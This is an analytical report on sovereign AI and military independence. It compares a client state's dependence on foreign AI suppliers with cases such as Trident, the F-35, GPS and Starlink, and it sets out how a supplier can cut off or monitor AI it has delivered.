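# Sovereign AI, supplier control and independent military capability

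## What sovereign AI is and why independence matters

Sovereign AI refers to government-backed efforts to build national computing capacity, AI models or data for strategic reasons. Such programmes multiplied after 2023, as officials outside the United States and China worried about how much of the technology came from those two countries. An index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to its report *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Most of the projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. This makes it hard to estimate from them how many states hold advanced AI that could matter in a war, because the supplier or its government may be able to withdraw the technology.

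One example is the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists as an operational project with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A department of the emirate's government sponsors it, the Emirati group G42 provides the underlying infrastructure, and the American company Oracle runs the cloud. Its stated purpose is to support government services and regulated industries, not the military. If the Emirati armed forces ran an American model on it to plan operations, they would be using a facility that stands on Emirati soil and that the state chose to pay for, but the chips, the operator and the model would all come from companies that answer to the US government. One could reasonably call the United Arab Emirates a separate AI power in that case, or call the whole arrangement an extension of American power in the Gulf.

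In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the episode as proof that a producer state, one whose own firms build frontier models, can revoke access within days. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and in 2026 the producer states are the United States and China. A client state gets such models, or the chips to run them, from a producer.

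### The layers of supply

AI reaches a military user through several layers of supply, each dependent on the one before it. The first is chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Even the two producer states depend on foreign suppliers for the best of these machines. The second layer is the chips themselves. Nvidia and other American firms design most of the leading ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The chips go into data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts.

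Somebody then has to operate the cluster by scheduling jobs, patching software and deciding who may log in. This work is called cloud operation, and the operator doesn't have to be the owner. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored on the running machines. The last part is the applications, such as a tool that sorts satellite images for an analyst.

Other writers divide the stack differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a popular five-layer version running from energy to applications, while Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, has eight layers and includes education and cybersecurity. For military purposes, the exact number seems less important than the direction in which failures spread. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes this point about data centres generally,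 describing lost control at one layer as spreading upward and weakening control at every layer above, however sound those layers are in themselves. A targeting tool that Emirati engineers wrote and fully understand still stops working if the model beneath it stops. How quickly the effects appear depends heavily on the layer. A state that loses its cloud operator may lose the service the same day, whereas one that loses access to new chips keeps its old ones running and falls behind gradually.

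### Training, inference and the weights

Compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, is needed for both training and inference. Training produces the weights. For example, a consortium led by SK Telecom in South Korea spent about 73 days on the main training run of a 519-billion-parameter model, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to CNAS. Inference is running the finished model. A single request takes far less compute than training, but requests continue for as long as the model is in use, and they would presumably be more frequent in a war.

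The gap between the cost of training frontier models and the cost of running good ones has widened. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the final training run of a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times more expensive each year since 2020, on course to pass a billion dollars by 2027. They put the cost of a national inference capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions. A middle-sized state can therefore afford to run good models even after it has given up on training the best ones, and most realistic forms of sovereignty involve running models rather than training them.

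How a state gets its inference matters as much as how much it has. The weakest position is remote access through an API, where the user sends requests over the internet to the developer's machines and the state holds no part of the system. This is also the most common arrangement, covering 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. In the strongest position, a state stores the model's weights on its own machines and its own staff can start the model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, make this possible for anyone with suitable hardware. In between are deployments where a foreign company's closed model runs inside the client's borders, which can look just like ownership from outside, but the company controls access to it.

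Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, note that models need updates, retraining and connections to outside services, each of which can later introduce a foreign dependency. A state might hold the weights at first and still find after two years that the useful version of the system is held abroad.

The Abu Dhabi question therefore depends partly on how the armed forces access the American model, a detail that announcements of such projects often leave out. A cut-off (the withdrawal of chips, services, updates or model access by a supplier or its government) leaves them with an expensive hall of idle chips if they use the model through an API, but they keep a fallback if they hold the weights and can run them unaided.

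### What "sovereign" covers

CNAS defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed AI initiative that is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and involves material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. The methodology for its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) turns this definition into three requirements: material government support, sovereign intent, and a substantive deployment. Where governments disclose budgets, the public contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Computing hardware must be located in the country, or in the region for shared programmes, and buying ordinary API access does not count.

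The CNAS criteria are a sensible way to track effort, and they are stricter than many definitions of sovereign AI, but they reveal very little about independence. A computing scheme qualifies even if a vendor operates the hardware, and no criterion covers whether a supplier could withdraw the capability. CNAS acknowledges this limit and regards full sovereignty as unachievable for any country, including the United States.

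Other definitions are looser and less closely tied to the military question. CSET quotes one from IBM under which organisations as well as nations can have AI sovereignty. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about critical AI, short of literal self-sufficiency. Researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment met at a workshop in June 2026, days after the American directive. Their memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, suggests that "AI agency" would be a better term, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its national interests.

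Most governments probably want agency, which includes playing suppliers off against each other, bargaining for guaranteed access and keeping some domestic capacity in reserve. But a country can have plenty of agency in peacetime and still be unable to keep its AI running through a month of fighting if Washington objects to the war.

Singh and Sengupta formalize a related idea, managed interdependence, by calculating sovereignty (S) as a weighted sum of four pillars, each scored between 0 and 1: data (D), compute (C), control of models (M) and the embedding of local norms (N).

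S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights add up to 1

Their planner then chooses how to spend a fixed budget across the pillars and how open to be to the outside world, with openness O running from 0 (self-sufficiency) to 1 (fully networked). The aim is to maximise

αS + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + kO) − λpO

The middle term is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as openness increases, and the last term is the harm from exposure. α is the weight on sovereignty, and λ is the planner's sensitivity to risk. Setting the derivative with respect to O to zero gives a best level of openness of (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, if this is between 0 and 1. A government that worries more about exposure opens up less, but total isolation is best only in extreme cases.

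This seems reasonable as a guide to industrial policy, but it has two problems as a measure of military independence. First, a weighted sum lets strength in one pillar make up for weakness in another, so excellent language data can offset a shortage of chips, which it could not do in a war. Second, the penalty for exposure rises gradually with openness, whereas a cut-off removes a whole layer at once.

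In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) offer a definition closer to a defence planner's concerns. They distinguish national power in AI, which includes capability from abroad, from sovereignty, which is the share of that power a nation draws from its own sources. They propose two ratios of sovereign to total capability, one for computing power and one for each generation of frontier models. They describe both as notional and have not yet calculated them for real countries. They compare AI to air forces. A state that buys foreign fighters but cannot design or build them stays reliant on its supplier, and one that flies from a borrowed airfield can lose access to it. By that reasoning, the Emirates could have high AI power but low sovereignty.

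An independent actor is better understood as a state that can start and sustain military use of AI without another state's consent. A share of capability is not quite the right measure, since half of a large capability might be enough to fight with when half of a small one might not be. The condition can be divided into four tests.

### How much the two producers hold

Published figures on the dominance of the United States and China measure different things at different dates, though people often quote them as if they were one figure. Most come from Epoch AI, a research group. It has estimated the performance of known chip clusters in each country, using the dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). More recently, it has used customs records to work out where chips ended up, and it summarises the result in *Geopolitics of AI*. It has also estimated who owns the chips, in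 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Measure | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chip clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | published October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
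| Notable models released | 50 | 30 | 2025 | Stanford HAI |

The familiar claim that the two countries have 90 per cent of frontier computing power comes from the oldest row. CNAS and Woodward and Rogoyski both repeat it in 2026. The newer customs estimate leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, up from 10. Some of the difference may be real growth elsewhere and some may come from the change of method, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

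The contrast between location and ownership matters more for client states. If Oracle owns chips in Abu Dhabi, they count towards the Emirates by location but towards an American company by ownership. Neither measure shows who uses the chips, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. The ownership figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's total compute through 2025.

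Leading models are even more concentrated. Stanford HAI counted five notable models from South Korea in 2025 and no more than one from any other country outside the United States and China. Its list is hand-picked and assigns models to countries by their authors' institutions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty of the top-ranked models came from the United States and China. CNAS says "virtually all" top-ranked models did, based on a public leaderboard at the end of July 2026.

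China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute, and Epoch AI expects its main chipmaker, Huawei, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Yet China is clearly a separate AI power, because its own firms build the models and increasingly the chips. Independence therefore doesn't require a large share of the world's compute, nor does a very large data centre guarantee it.

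### Why forecasters count actors

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses several ways advanced AI could make war more likely, including shorter decision times in a crisis, fear that a rival is about to pull ahead, and miscalculation. Miscalculation is a particular problem because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can each believe that they would win. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, but the same mechanisms apply to any pair of armed rivals, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states. Two states make one pair, five make ten, and ten make forty-five. The risk of accidents also grows with the number of states. If each state had a 2 per cent chance a year of launching an attack by mistake (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such attack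 in a given year would be about 4 per cent with two states and 18 per cent with ten.

This arithmetic assumes that every pair of states is a potential rivalry and that every state decides for itself. The second assumption may not hold for client states, since several of them may depend on one supplier that can hold them all back or leave them all exposed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly warns that when the spread of AI capability drives several routes to catastrophe at once, estimating each route separately may count the same risk more than once. A forecaster could overcount risk in this way by treating every owner of a large data centre as a full actor, or undercount it by including only the two producers.

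The count also depends on how much AI is enough, and "militarily decisive" has no agreed threshold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the strongest sense, in which a decisive advantage would let its holder forcibly stop every other AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a comparable "strategic monopoly" and suggests that some leaders might attack first to prevent a rival from reaching it. Whether such an advantage is possible is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They also cite others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

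By that standard, at most one state could ever qualify, and client states would hardly matter. This report uses a lower standard and calls AI militarily decisive if it is enough to change the outcome of a war between states. The threshold therefore depends on the opponent, since a system that would decide a war against a neighbour might make no difference against a producer state. A state also does not always need a frontier model to meet it. Stanford FSI distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that require the frontier, and finds that national strategies often don't specify which uses belong in each group.

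## What makes a military capability independent

The four tests are permission, endurance, renewal and secrecy. Each concerns a state's relationship with one foreign supplier that helped provide a capability the state uses, so it can be independent of one supplier but dependent on another.

Permission is the ability to use the capability against the supplier's wishes when everything is working. A supplier can prevent use by withholding a required code, running the service itself, or having its own staff do an essential job. Pressure from outside the capability doesn't count. In 1956 the United States forced Britain out of Suez largely by threatening the pound, without interfering with British weapons. If such threats counted, almost every state would fail this test.

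Endurance is how long a capability can still do its job after a complete cut-off. Renewal is the ability to replace and improve it without help. The two are easiest to judge together. If a force can last E years without its supplier and the state needs R years to build a substitute, a permanent cut-off leaves the state without the capability for R − E years, or not at all if E is at least R. In a short war R hardly matters, because the fighting ends before the state could build a substitute.

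Secrecy is the ability to prepare and use the capability without the supplier seeing. A supplier that sees an operation coming has time to object, cut off the user or warn the other side, so a state that fails the secrecy test may also fail the permission test.

Governments have been reluctant to commit to definitions of this sort. In March 2026 a UK Parliament committee reported that the British government had no agreed written definition of a sovereign capability, and asked it to produce one with different levels. The government declined in a reply that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published that June, saying it wanted a flexible approach and feared that a published list of priorities would show hostile states where the country was weak. That concern is a fair objection to publishing a list, but a weaker reason to avoid a definition, since a definition doesn't reveal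 weaknesses until someone applies it to a particular system.

### Ownership and location

SAGE International Australia's *The Sovereignty Illusion* distinguishes between owning military equipment and controlling military capability, and proposes judging sovereignty by what a government could do alone under adverse conditions. Ownership and control can differ widely. Turkey formally took delivery of its first F-35 fighters in Texas in 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training. A year later Washington expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and the jets never went to Turkey.

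Location is also a poor guide to independence. American nuclear bombs have been stored in Germany for decades without giving Germany a nuclear force. Britain does have a nuclear force, although its Trident missiles come from a stock that the US Navy keeps in Georgia. Writers disagree about who owns those missiles, but ownership makes no difference to who can fire them. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) describes them as purchased. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* describes Britain as leasing them from a common pool, and also as owning the ones it deploys.

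### Trident

Trident is probably the most closely argued case of an independent force built on foreign equipment. Britain has four Vanguard-class submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. Each can carry up to sixteen American-built Trident II D5 missiles, which are fitted with British warheads. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* states that Trident has been the country's only nuclear delivery system since 1998.

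"Independent" once had a stricter meaning than it does now. In a Lords debate (Hansard, *Tuesday 1st July 2025*, 2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Wallace of Saltaire recalled that when the government announced an independent deterrent in 1957, it meant independent of the United States, with a British warhead and a British means of delivery. Britain later bought American missiles, first Polaris and then Trident, but ministers still called the deterrent independent.

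Acronym Institute's *House of Commons Defence Committee Recommendations on Trident replacement* (2006) gives the committee's distinction between independence of operation and independence of acquisition. Britain had chosen independence of operation, while France had paid significantly more to have independence of acquisition as well. Of the four tests, independence of operation covers permission, secrecy and enough endurance to carry out an attack, while independence of acquisition is mostly about renewal.

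The case that Britain can launch without American permission is strong. The government's reply to the committee, reproduced in Acronym Institute's *[T]he UK Trident system is fully operationally independent of the US* (2006), states that only the Prime Minister can authorise a launch and that the order travels over British equipment with British codes. The missile steers by inertial guidance, which tracks the missile's own motion, and doesn't use GPS. Ministers have held to this position ever since, most recently in Hansard's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026). The US also has no code to withhold. UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent* explains that British weapons have no permissive action link, the electronic lock that keeps a warhead inert until someone enters a code, and that only military discipline prevents an unauthorised launch.

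Pugwash, an anti-nuclear network of scientists, disagrees. In a study that The Guardian quoted, it argued that Britain relies on American software for all aspects of nuclear targeting, and that this would constrain any attack Washington opposed. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software already on the submarine would presumably keep running, and the constraint would apply mainly to planning against new targets after American support stopped. Neither account is evidence that the United States could halt a launch.

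The argument over endurance is harder to resolve. From 2011 to 2014 the disarmament group BASIC ran the Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry into British nuclear policy. According to BASIC's *The Trident Commission*, its eight members included two former defence secretaries, Des Browne and Malcolm Rifkind, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Guthrie. Their final report, as quoted in a news article archived by News Sniffer, found that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the force would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years". Some retellings are harsher. BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* repeats a newspaper's reading that the deterrent would last months at best, without the Commission's "probably".

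UK Defence Journal's article on operational independence puts the figure at several years and perhaps a decade or more, because Britain has stockpiles, spare components, trained staff and some maintenance capacity of its own. Neither the article nor the Commission shows a calculation. The Commission's members had better access to the secret details, and two of them had run the Ministry of Defence. But Chatham House reports that the missiles go back to the United States for scheduled maintenance only every few years, so it is unclear why all of them would fail within months. The Commission may have meant the whole system, including parts and technical support that Britain needs far more often than missile overhauls. It may also have meant that Britain would be unable to maintain continuous patrols, rather than unable to fire at all.

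Trident clearly fails on renewal. Lockheed Martin makes and maintains the missiles, and Britain also buys American aeroshells, which it needs to produce its warheads. The United States also sets the timetable. In 2006 the missile had a planned life of about 25 years in British service, the US Navy had just decided to extend the life of its own missiles into the 2040s, and Britain could only choose whether to join the extension. The Defence Committee thought at the time that replacing Trident would take about 14 years, and the government considered it imprudent to assume that even new submarines could be ready that soon. If 14 years is a fair estimate of R, a permanent cut-off would leave Britain without a working force for about four years on the generous estimate of endurance and for more than thirteen on the Commission's. Chatham House suggests that buying French missiles might be quicker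 than developing British ones, if they could be made to fit the submarines, but Britain would then depend on a French supplier.

A treaty protects the arrangement. It has run indefinitely since 2024 and is difficult to terminate, though Chatham House warns that Washington could ignore it or threaten to do so as leverage. The parliamentary committee wants Britain to move away from such a dependent relationship. In response, the government quoted a phrase from a speech by the Prime Minister, "interdependence and not overdependence".

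Trident does well on secrecy. A submarine can stay submerged for months without outside support. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew knew the other was there. American engineers who service the missiles must know a good deal about how many Britain has and what condition they are in, but they need not know where the submarine is or what orders it has received.

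### The French force and NATO's shared bombs

France shows what passing the renewal test costs. The House of Commons Library describes France's nuclear capability as entirely sovereign, including the industry behind it, and reports that the force has historically taken 10 to 11 per cent of the French defence budget. Trident took about 6 per cent of the British defence budget in 2023, according to Chatham House. The comparison is rough because the two countries' accounting differs and the figures cover different years. Chatham House also notes that France has been reluctant to accept allies' financial support for its deterrent, in case the contributions came with restrictions.

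Even the French nuclear force has had some American help. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that American officials had secretly advised French weapons designers during the 1970s. The aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, which can launch nuclear-armed fighters, uses American-made catapults. Neither gives Washington a hold over the French submarines, which carry French missiles and warheads, but both suggest that complete independence in renewal is rare.

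The nuclear bombs that the United States keeps in Europe under NATO's sharing arrangements do not give the host countries an independent capability. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that there are about a hundred, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Several hosts provide aircraft and crews who train to drop them. But American personnel guard the bombs in peacetime, the bombs have coded locks called permissive action links, and a mission needs authorisation from the American president and political approval from NATO. A host that wanted to use a bomb against Washington's wishes would have to seize it and defeat the lock. If the United States took the bombs home, the host's nuclear role would end immediately. Belgium is therefore not a nuclear power, even though the bombs are on its territory and its pilots would drop them.

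### The F-35

Few buyers of the American F-35 fighter can keep it effective without outside help with parts, software and data. Buyers hold the aircraft at their own bases and their own pilots fly it, and no one has documented an American code that a foreign air force must request before take-off. The UK Parliament committee lists the F-35, Trident maintenance and intelligence sharing among the ties to Washington that may affect British security.

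Operators draw spare parts from a shared global pool that the American programme manages. A logistics system called ALIS, now being replaced by ODIN, tracks each aircraft's faults and maintenance through American-run servers. American officials have in the past said the aircraft could fly for about thirty days without connecting to the system. The aircraft also needs mission data files, libraries of radar signals and other signatures it uses to recognise threats. Specialists prepare these at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Britain and Australia also have their own laboratory for the work. A plane with old files can still fly, but its pilot knows less about any radar an enemy has changed since the last update.

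ALIS also sent more information to the United States than several partner governments wanted. They objected, and the manufacturer developed filters that let them withhold some of it. Israel went further than most buyers and negotiated the right to add its own command and electronic-warfare systems.

The United States could ground or weaken a foreign F-35 fleet over weeks and months by stopping parts and data, so it matters less than it might seem whether the aircraft contains a kill switch, a hidden means of disabling it from a distance. European politicians and newspapers began to ask whether it did in March 2025, as relations between Washington and Europe worsened. The American programme office denied this, and the Belgian and Swiss defence authorities also played the idea down. No public evidence of a kill switch has appeared, but buyers can't easily rule one out because the United States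 announced in 2009 that it would not give any partner the aircraft's source code.

The only documented F-35 cut-off was the non-delivery of Turkey's aircraft. Turkey had planned to buy about a hundred. It lost all of them and its place in the supply chain, and years later it still had none.

### GPS and Galileo

The supplier of GPS openly degraded the service as a matter of policy. The US military runs the satellites, and through the 1990s it added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. A civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, while American forces and approved allies decoded an accurate signal. The United States switched the errors off during the Gulf War, when its own troops were short of military receivers and carried civilian ones. President Clinton ended the practice for good in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold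 overnight. By then, users could partly correct the errors with ground stations at known positions, which measured the error and broadcast a correction.

The usual explanation for India's own navigation satellites includes an unproven claim that the United States refused India precise GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. The claim is common in Indian accounts, but public documents don't establish what India asked for or what the United States withheld.

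European governments wanted Galileo to be a satellite navigation system under civilian control that no foreign military could degrade. American officials lobbied against it, and in December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to warn that its signals might interfere with those of military GPS. The European Union approved Galileo's development a few months later and opened its first services in December 2016. Developing their own system therefore took more than fourteen years for a rich group of states that already built satellites and rockets, and they could use GPS the whole time.

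Galileo gave the Europeans only partial independence. Under a 2004 agreement, they adjusted its signals so that American forces could jam the open signal in a war zone without disrupting military GPS. When a technical fault took Galileo down for about a week in July 2019, most users barely noticed because their receivers fell back on GPS. Having two suppliers made their navigation more reliable than either supplier could alone. Britain, which had helped to build Galileo, lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the European Union.

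GPS is unusual in that a military can use it without the supplier knowing. A receiver transmits nothing, so the Americans who run the satellites can't tell who is using the signal or for what.

### Starlink and the intelligence pause

Ukraine has had more experience of supplier control than any other country at war. SpaceX opened its Starlink satellite internet service there within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on it for communications, drone video and artillery targeting.

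Several restrictions followed, and the evidence for them varies. In September 2022 Ukrainian naval drones set out to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea and lost their Starlink connection. Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the service off. He later corrected this, saying that coverage near Crimea had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent request to extend it. In July 2025 a Reuters investigation reported a more serious restriction, a shutdown that Musk had ordered during the Ukrainian counter-offensive of late September 2022. It said that staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals in areas including Kherson, that troops lost drone surveillance, and that long-range artillery lost its targeting. An encirclement of Russian forces in one town stalled, though Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The length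 of the outage is not publicly known.

Other events are better established. CNN reported that about 1,300 Ukrainian military terminals went offline in October 2022 because of a dispute over payment. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. None of this required a hidden switch, because SpaceX operates the network, decides where it works and can see where each terminal is.

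After a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025. On 5 March, American officials confirmed that they had also stopped sharing intelligence. The United States restored both on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. Ukraine lost American targeting information for roughly a week, although accounts differ on how complete the stoppage was. American officials also suspended Ukraine's access to a government portal for commercial images from satellites owned by Maxar, a private company. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere, but it had built the portal into its planning.

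During the same week, Russian troops recaptured most of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Some Ukrainian officers blamed the pause for losses there. The pause may well have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks and the position was already failing. The longer-term effect is easier to see. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was now providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. He gave no breakdown, and a share of volume does not measure the quality of missile warnings, which few countries besides the United States can provide. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, Ukraine found another supplier for much of its intelligence within a year.

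### The cases compared

The scores below rate the independence of the user named in each row from its supplier. "None" under endurance means the capability stops at the cut-off or very soon after.

| Case | Permission | Endurance | Renewal | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear force | Yes | Indefinite | Yes | Yes |
| Trident (Britain) | Yes, on the public evidence | Months to a decade, disputed | No | Mostly |
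| NATO shared bombs (host states) | No | None | No | No |
| F-35 (most foreign buyers) | Yes, at first | Weeks to months, with falling quality | No | Partly |
| GPS (foreign civilian users) | No | None | Only by building a rival | Yes |
| Galileo (European Union as a whole) | Yes | Indefinite | Yes | Yes |
| Starlink (Ukraine) | No | None | Not yet | No |
| American intelligence (Ukraine, 2025) | No | None, apart from information already received | Partly, through other allies | No |

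Physical equipment generally scores better on endurance than a service does, because the user still has the equipment after the supplier leaves. The NATO bombs are the exception, since the supplier never handed them over. Trident and the F-35 show that a state can pass the permission test but fail on renewal for decades with little practical consequence, as long as the supplier stays friendly.

### Where AI differs

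Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, applies the worry about American suppliers to the British armed forces. Tinline writes that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology but that relying on it weakens sovereignty. Tinline argues that Britain can still develop AI and other advanced capabilities while keeping both its autonomy and the alliance. Trident, an American missile that only a British Prime Minister can fire, gives this position some support. But that arrangement works because the submarine carries everything it needs for months and the missile remains very effective as it ages.

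AI models become outdated much faster than missiles. The Trident missile's original design life was 25 years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite results, reported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2026, that show how publicly available AI models performed in a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier. A model that a state stored before a cut-off would work exactly as well as before, but its opponent's might be several times better by the second year of a war. In this respect, a stored model is more like the mission data on an F-35 than the aircraft itself. How much this matters depends on the task. Defending a network becomes harder when a rival has a better model to attack it with, but reading intercepted messages does not.

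Holding a model's weights makes a client state more independent because it can copy them onto every suitable cluster it has. Britain, by contrast, can't make a second Trident missile from one it already has. Using the model doesn't use it up, so the state can keep running it for as long as it has chips, electricity and people to maintain the machines. But because a client could also copy the weights elsewhere or lose them to a spy, suppliers have good reason not to hand them over, and the most advanced developers prefer to serve their models remotely.

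Like Starlink, AI served remotely has no endurance, and it offers less secrecy. SpaceX can see where a terminal is, but a company that serves a model remotely receives the content of each request, so a staff officer who asks the model to check the plan for an amphibious landing has sent the plan abroad. A contract may forbid the company to read it, and encryption may keep out everyone else, but the model has to process the text in some readable form on machines the supplier usually controls. Even running the model on the client's own premises may not keep its use secret from the supplier, because suppliers can build checks into the chips and software they deliver.

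The British government is putting £500 million into a Sovereign AI Fund, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist, suggested to the committee that sovereignty in AI could mean being able to develop, host, understand, test and govern systems. Britain could probably afford to host, test and govern models that it didn't train. It would then control their use but rely on a foreign supplier for the next version, roughly as it does with Trident, although with AI the next version is due in months.

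## How a supplier can control AI it has already delivered

After delivery, a client state may still need its supplier to answer requests, unlock software, replace broken chips or provide newer models. Supplier control is the power of a foreign firm or its government to deny, limit, watch or end a state's use of AI. How much of that power remains after delivery depends mostly on which parts of the system the client runs itself.

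### Weaponised interdependence

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. It argues that global networks tend to develop a few hubs that carry most of the traffic, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). One of its examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and Iran found it much harder to collect payment for its oil.

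AI has similar hubs, since a few American firms serve most of the leading models and another American firm, Nvidia, dominates the chip market. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that control over such bottlenecks may give states and companies structural power that doesn't come directly from military superiority. In some respects an AI hub reveals more than a bank network, since a payment message records little more than who paid whom and how much.

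The comparison with SWIFT fails once a supplier has delivered physical goods. Unlike a bank, which can't get its own copy of SWIFT, a state can take delivery of chips and sometimes model weights, after which its traffic no longer has to pass through the hub.

The two effects also conflict, because a government that cuts a client off stops learning what the client is doing. Cutting off one client gives every other client a reason to look for a different supplier. The government may therefore prefer a milder measure, such as slowing the service, refusing certain kinds of request, or providing a weaker model in place of the best one. The client might not notice for some time, because a model's answers vary in quality anyway.

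### Four ways of delivering a model

Suppose a client's naval staff use an American model to sort intercepted radio messages by urgency. The supplier's control over them depends on which of four arrangements they have.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the service | How fast | What the supplier can see | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model called over the internet | Supplier | Supplier or its government | Minutes, after a decision | Requests and answers | Saved results and the client's own software |
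| Model in a foreign-run cloud on the client's soil | Supplier or cloud operator | Operator, supplier or their governments | Minutes to days, or up to a year if a local partner runs the cloud | Amount of use, and content unless encryption hides it | Little, unless local staff can run the system |
| Closed model on isolated machines that the client runs | Client, in locked form | Nobody from a distance, if the isolation holds | Months to years, or sooner if a licence expires | Support requests and orders for parts | The installed model, on the machines the supplier provided |
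| Client's own weights on its own chips | Client | Nobody from a distance, on the public evidence | Years | Purchases and repairs, plus location if checks become law | Every model the client holds, on a shrinking stock of chips |

When the staff call the model over the internet, the developer can end their access by disabling an account or the whole model. The technical work takes minutes, but deciding to do it takes longer. After a cut-off, the staff keep the lists they have already saved but must sort the next day's messages by hand. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when the American order of June 2026 was issued, government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A developer that keeps its promise not to read requests can still count them, and a sudden tripling of traffic from a naval headquarters would suggest that something was about to happen.

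### Foreign-run clouds on the client's soil

A supplier that operates the machines can keep much of its control even when they are in the client's territory. Oracle, for example, operates the cloud housed in Abu Dhabi. The operator controls the software that checks passwords and starts machines, and its staff can usually work on that software from another country. The host government could seize the building, but it might not get the passwords or anyone who knew how to run the machines.

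Hosting an AI system in the client's own country doesn't prevent surveillance of its use. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. If the client encrypts its stored messages and holds the keys outside the provider's systems, the provider can't read them, but it can usually read messages while the model is processing them.

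Some suppliers now let a local company operate the systems they supply. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the local operator of Google Cloud Dedicated can keep it running for up to twelve months after losing all connection to Google's own servers. Updates are one way for a supplier to change a system it no longer runs, and the operator can block them in an extreme case. Customers or local partners can hold the root encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. Google plans to offer its Gemini models on this cloud but has given no date, and future deployments in countries with strict rules, such as France, will need separate approval.

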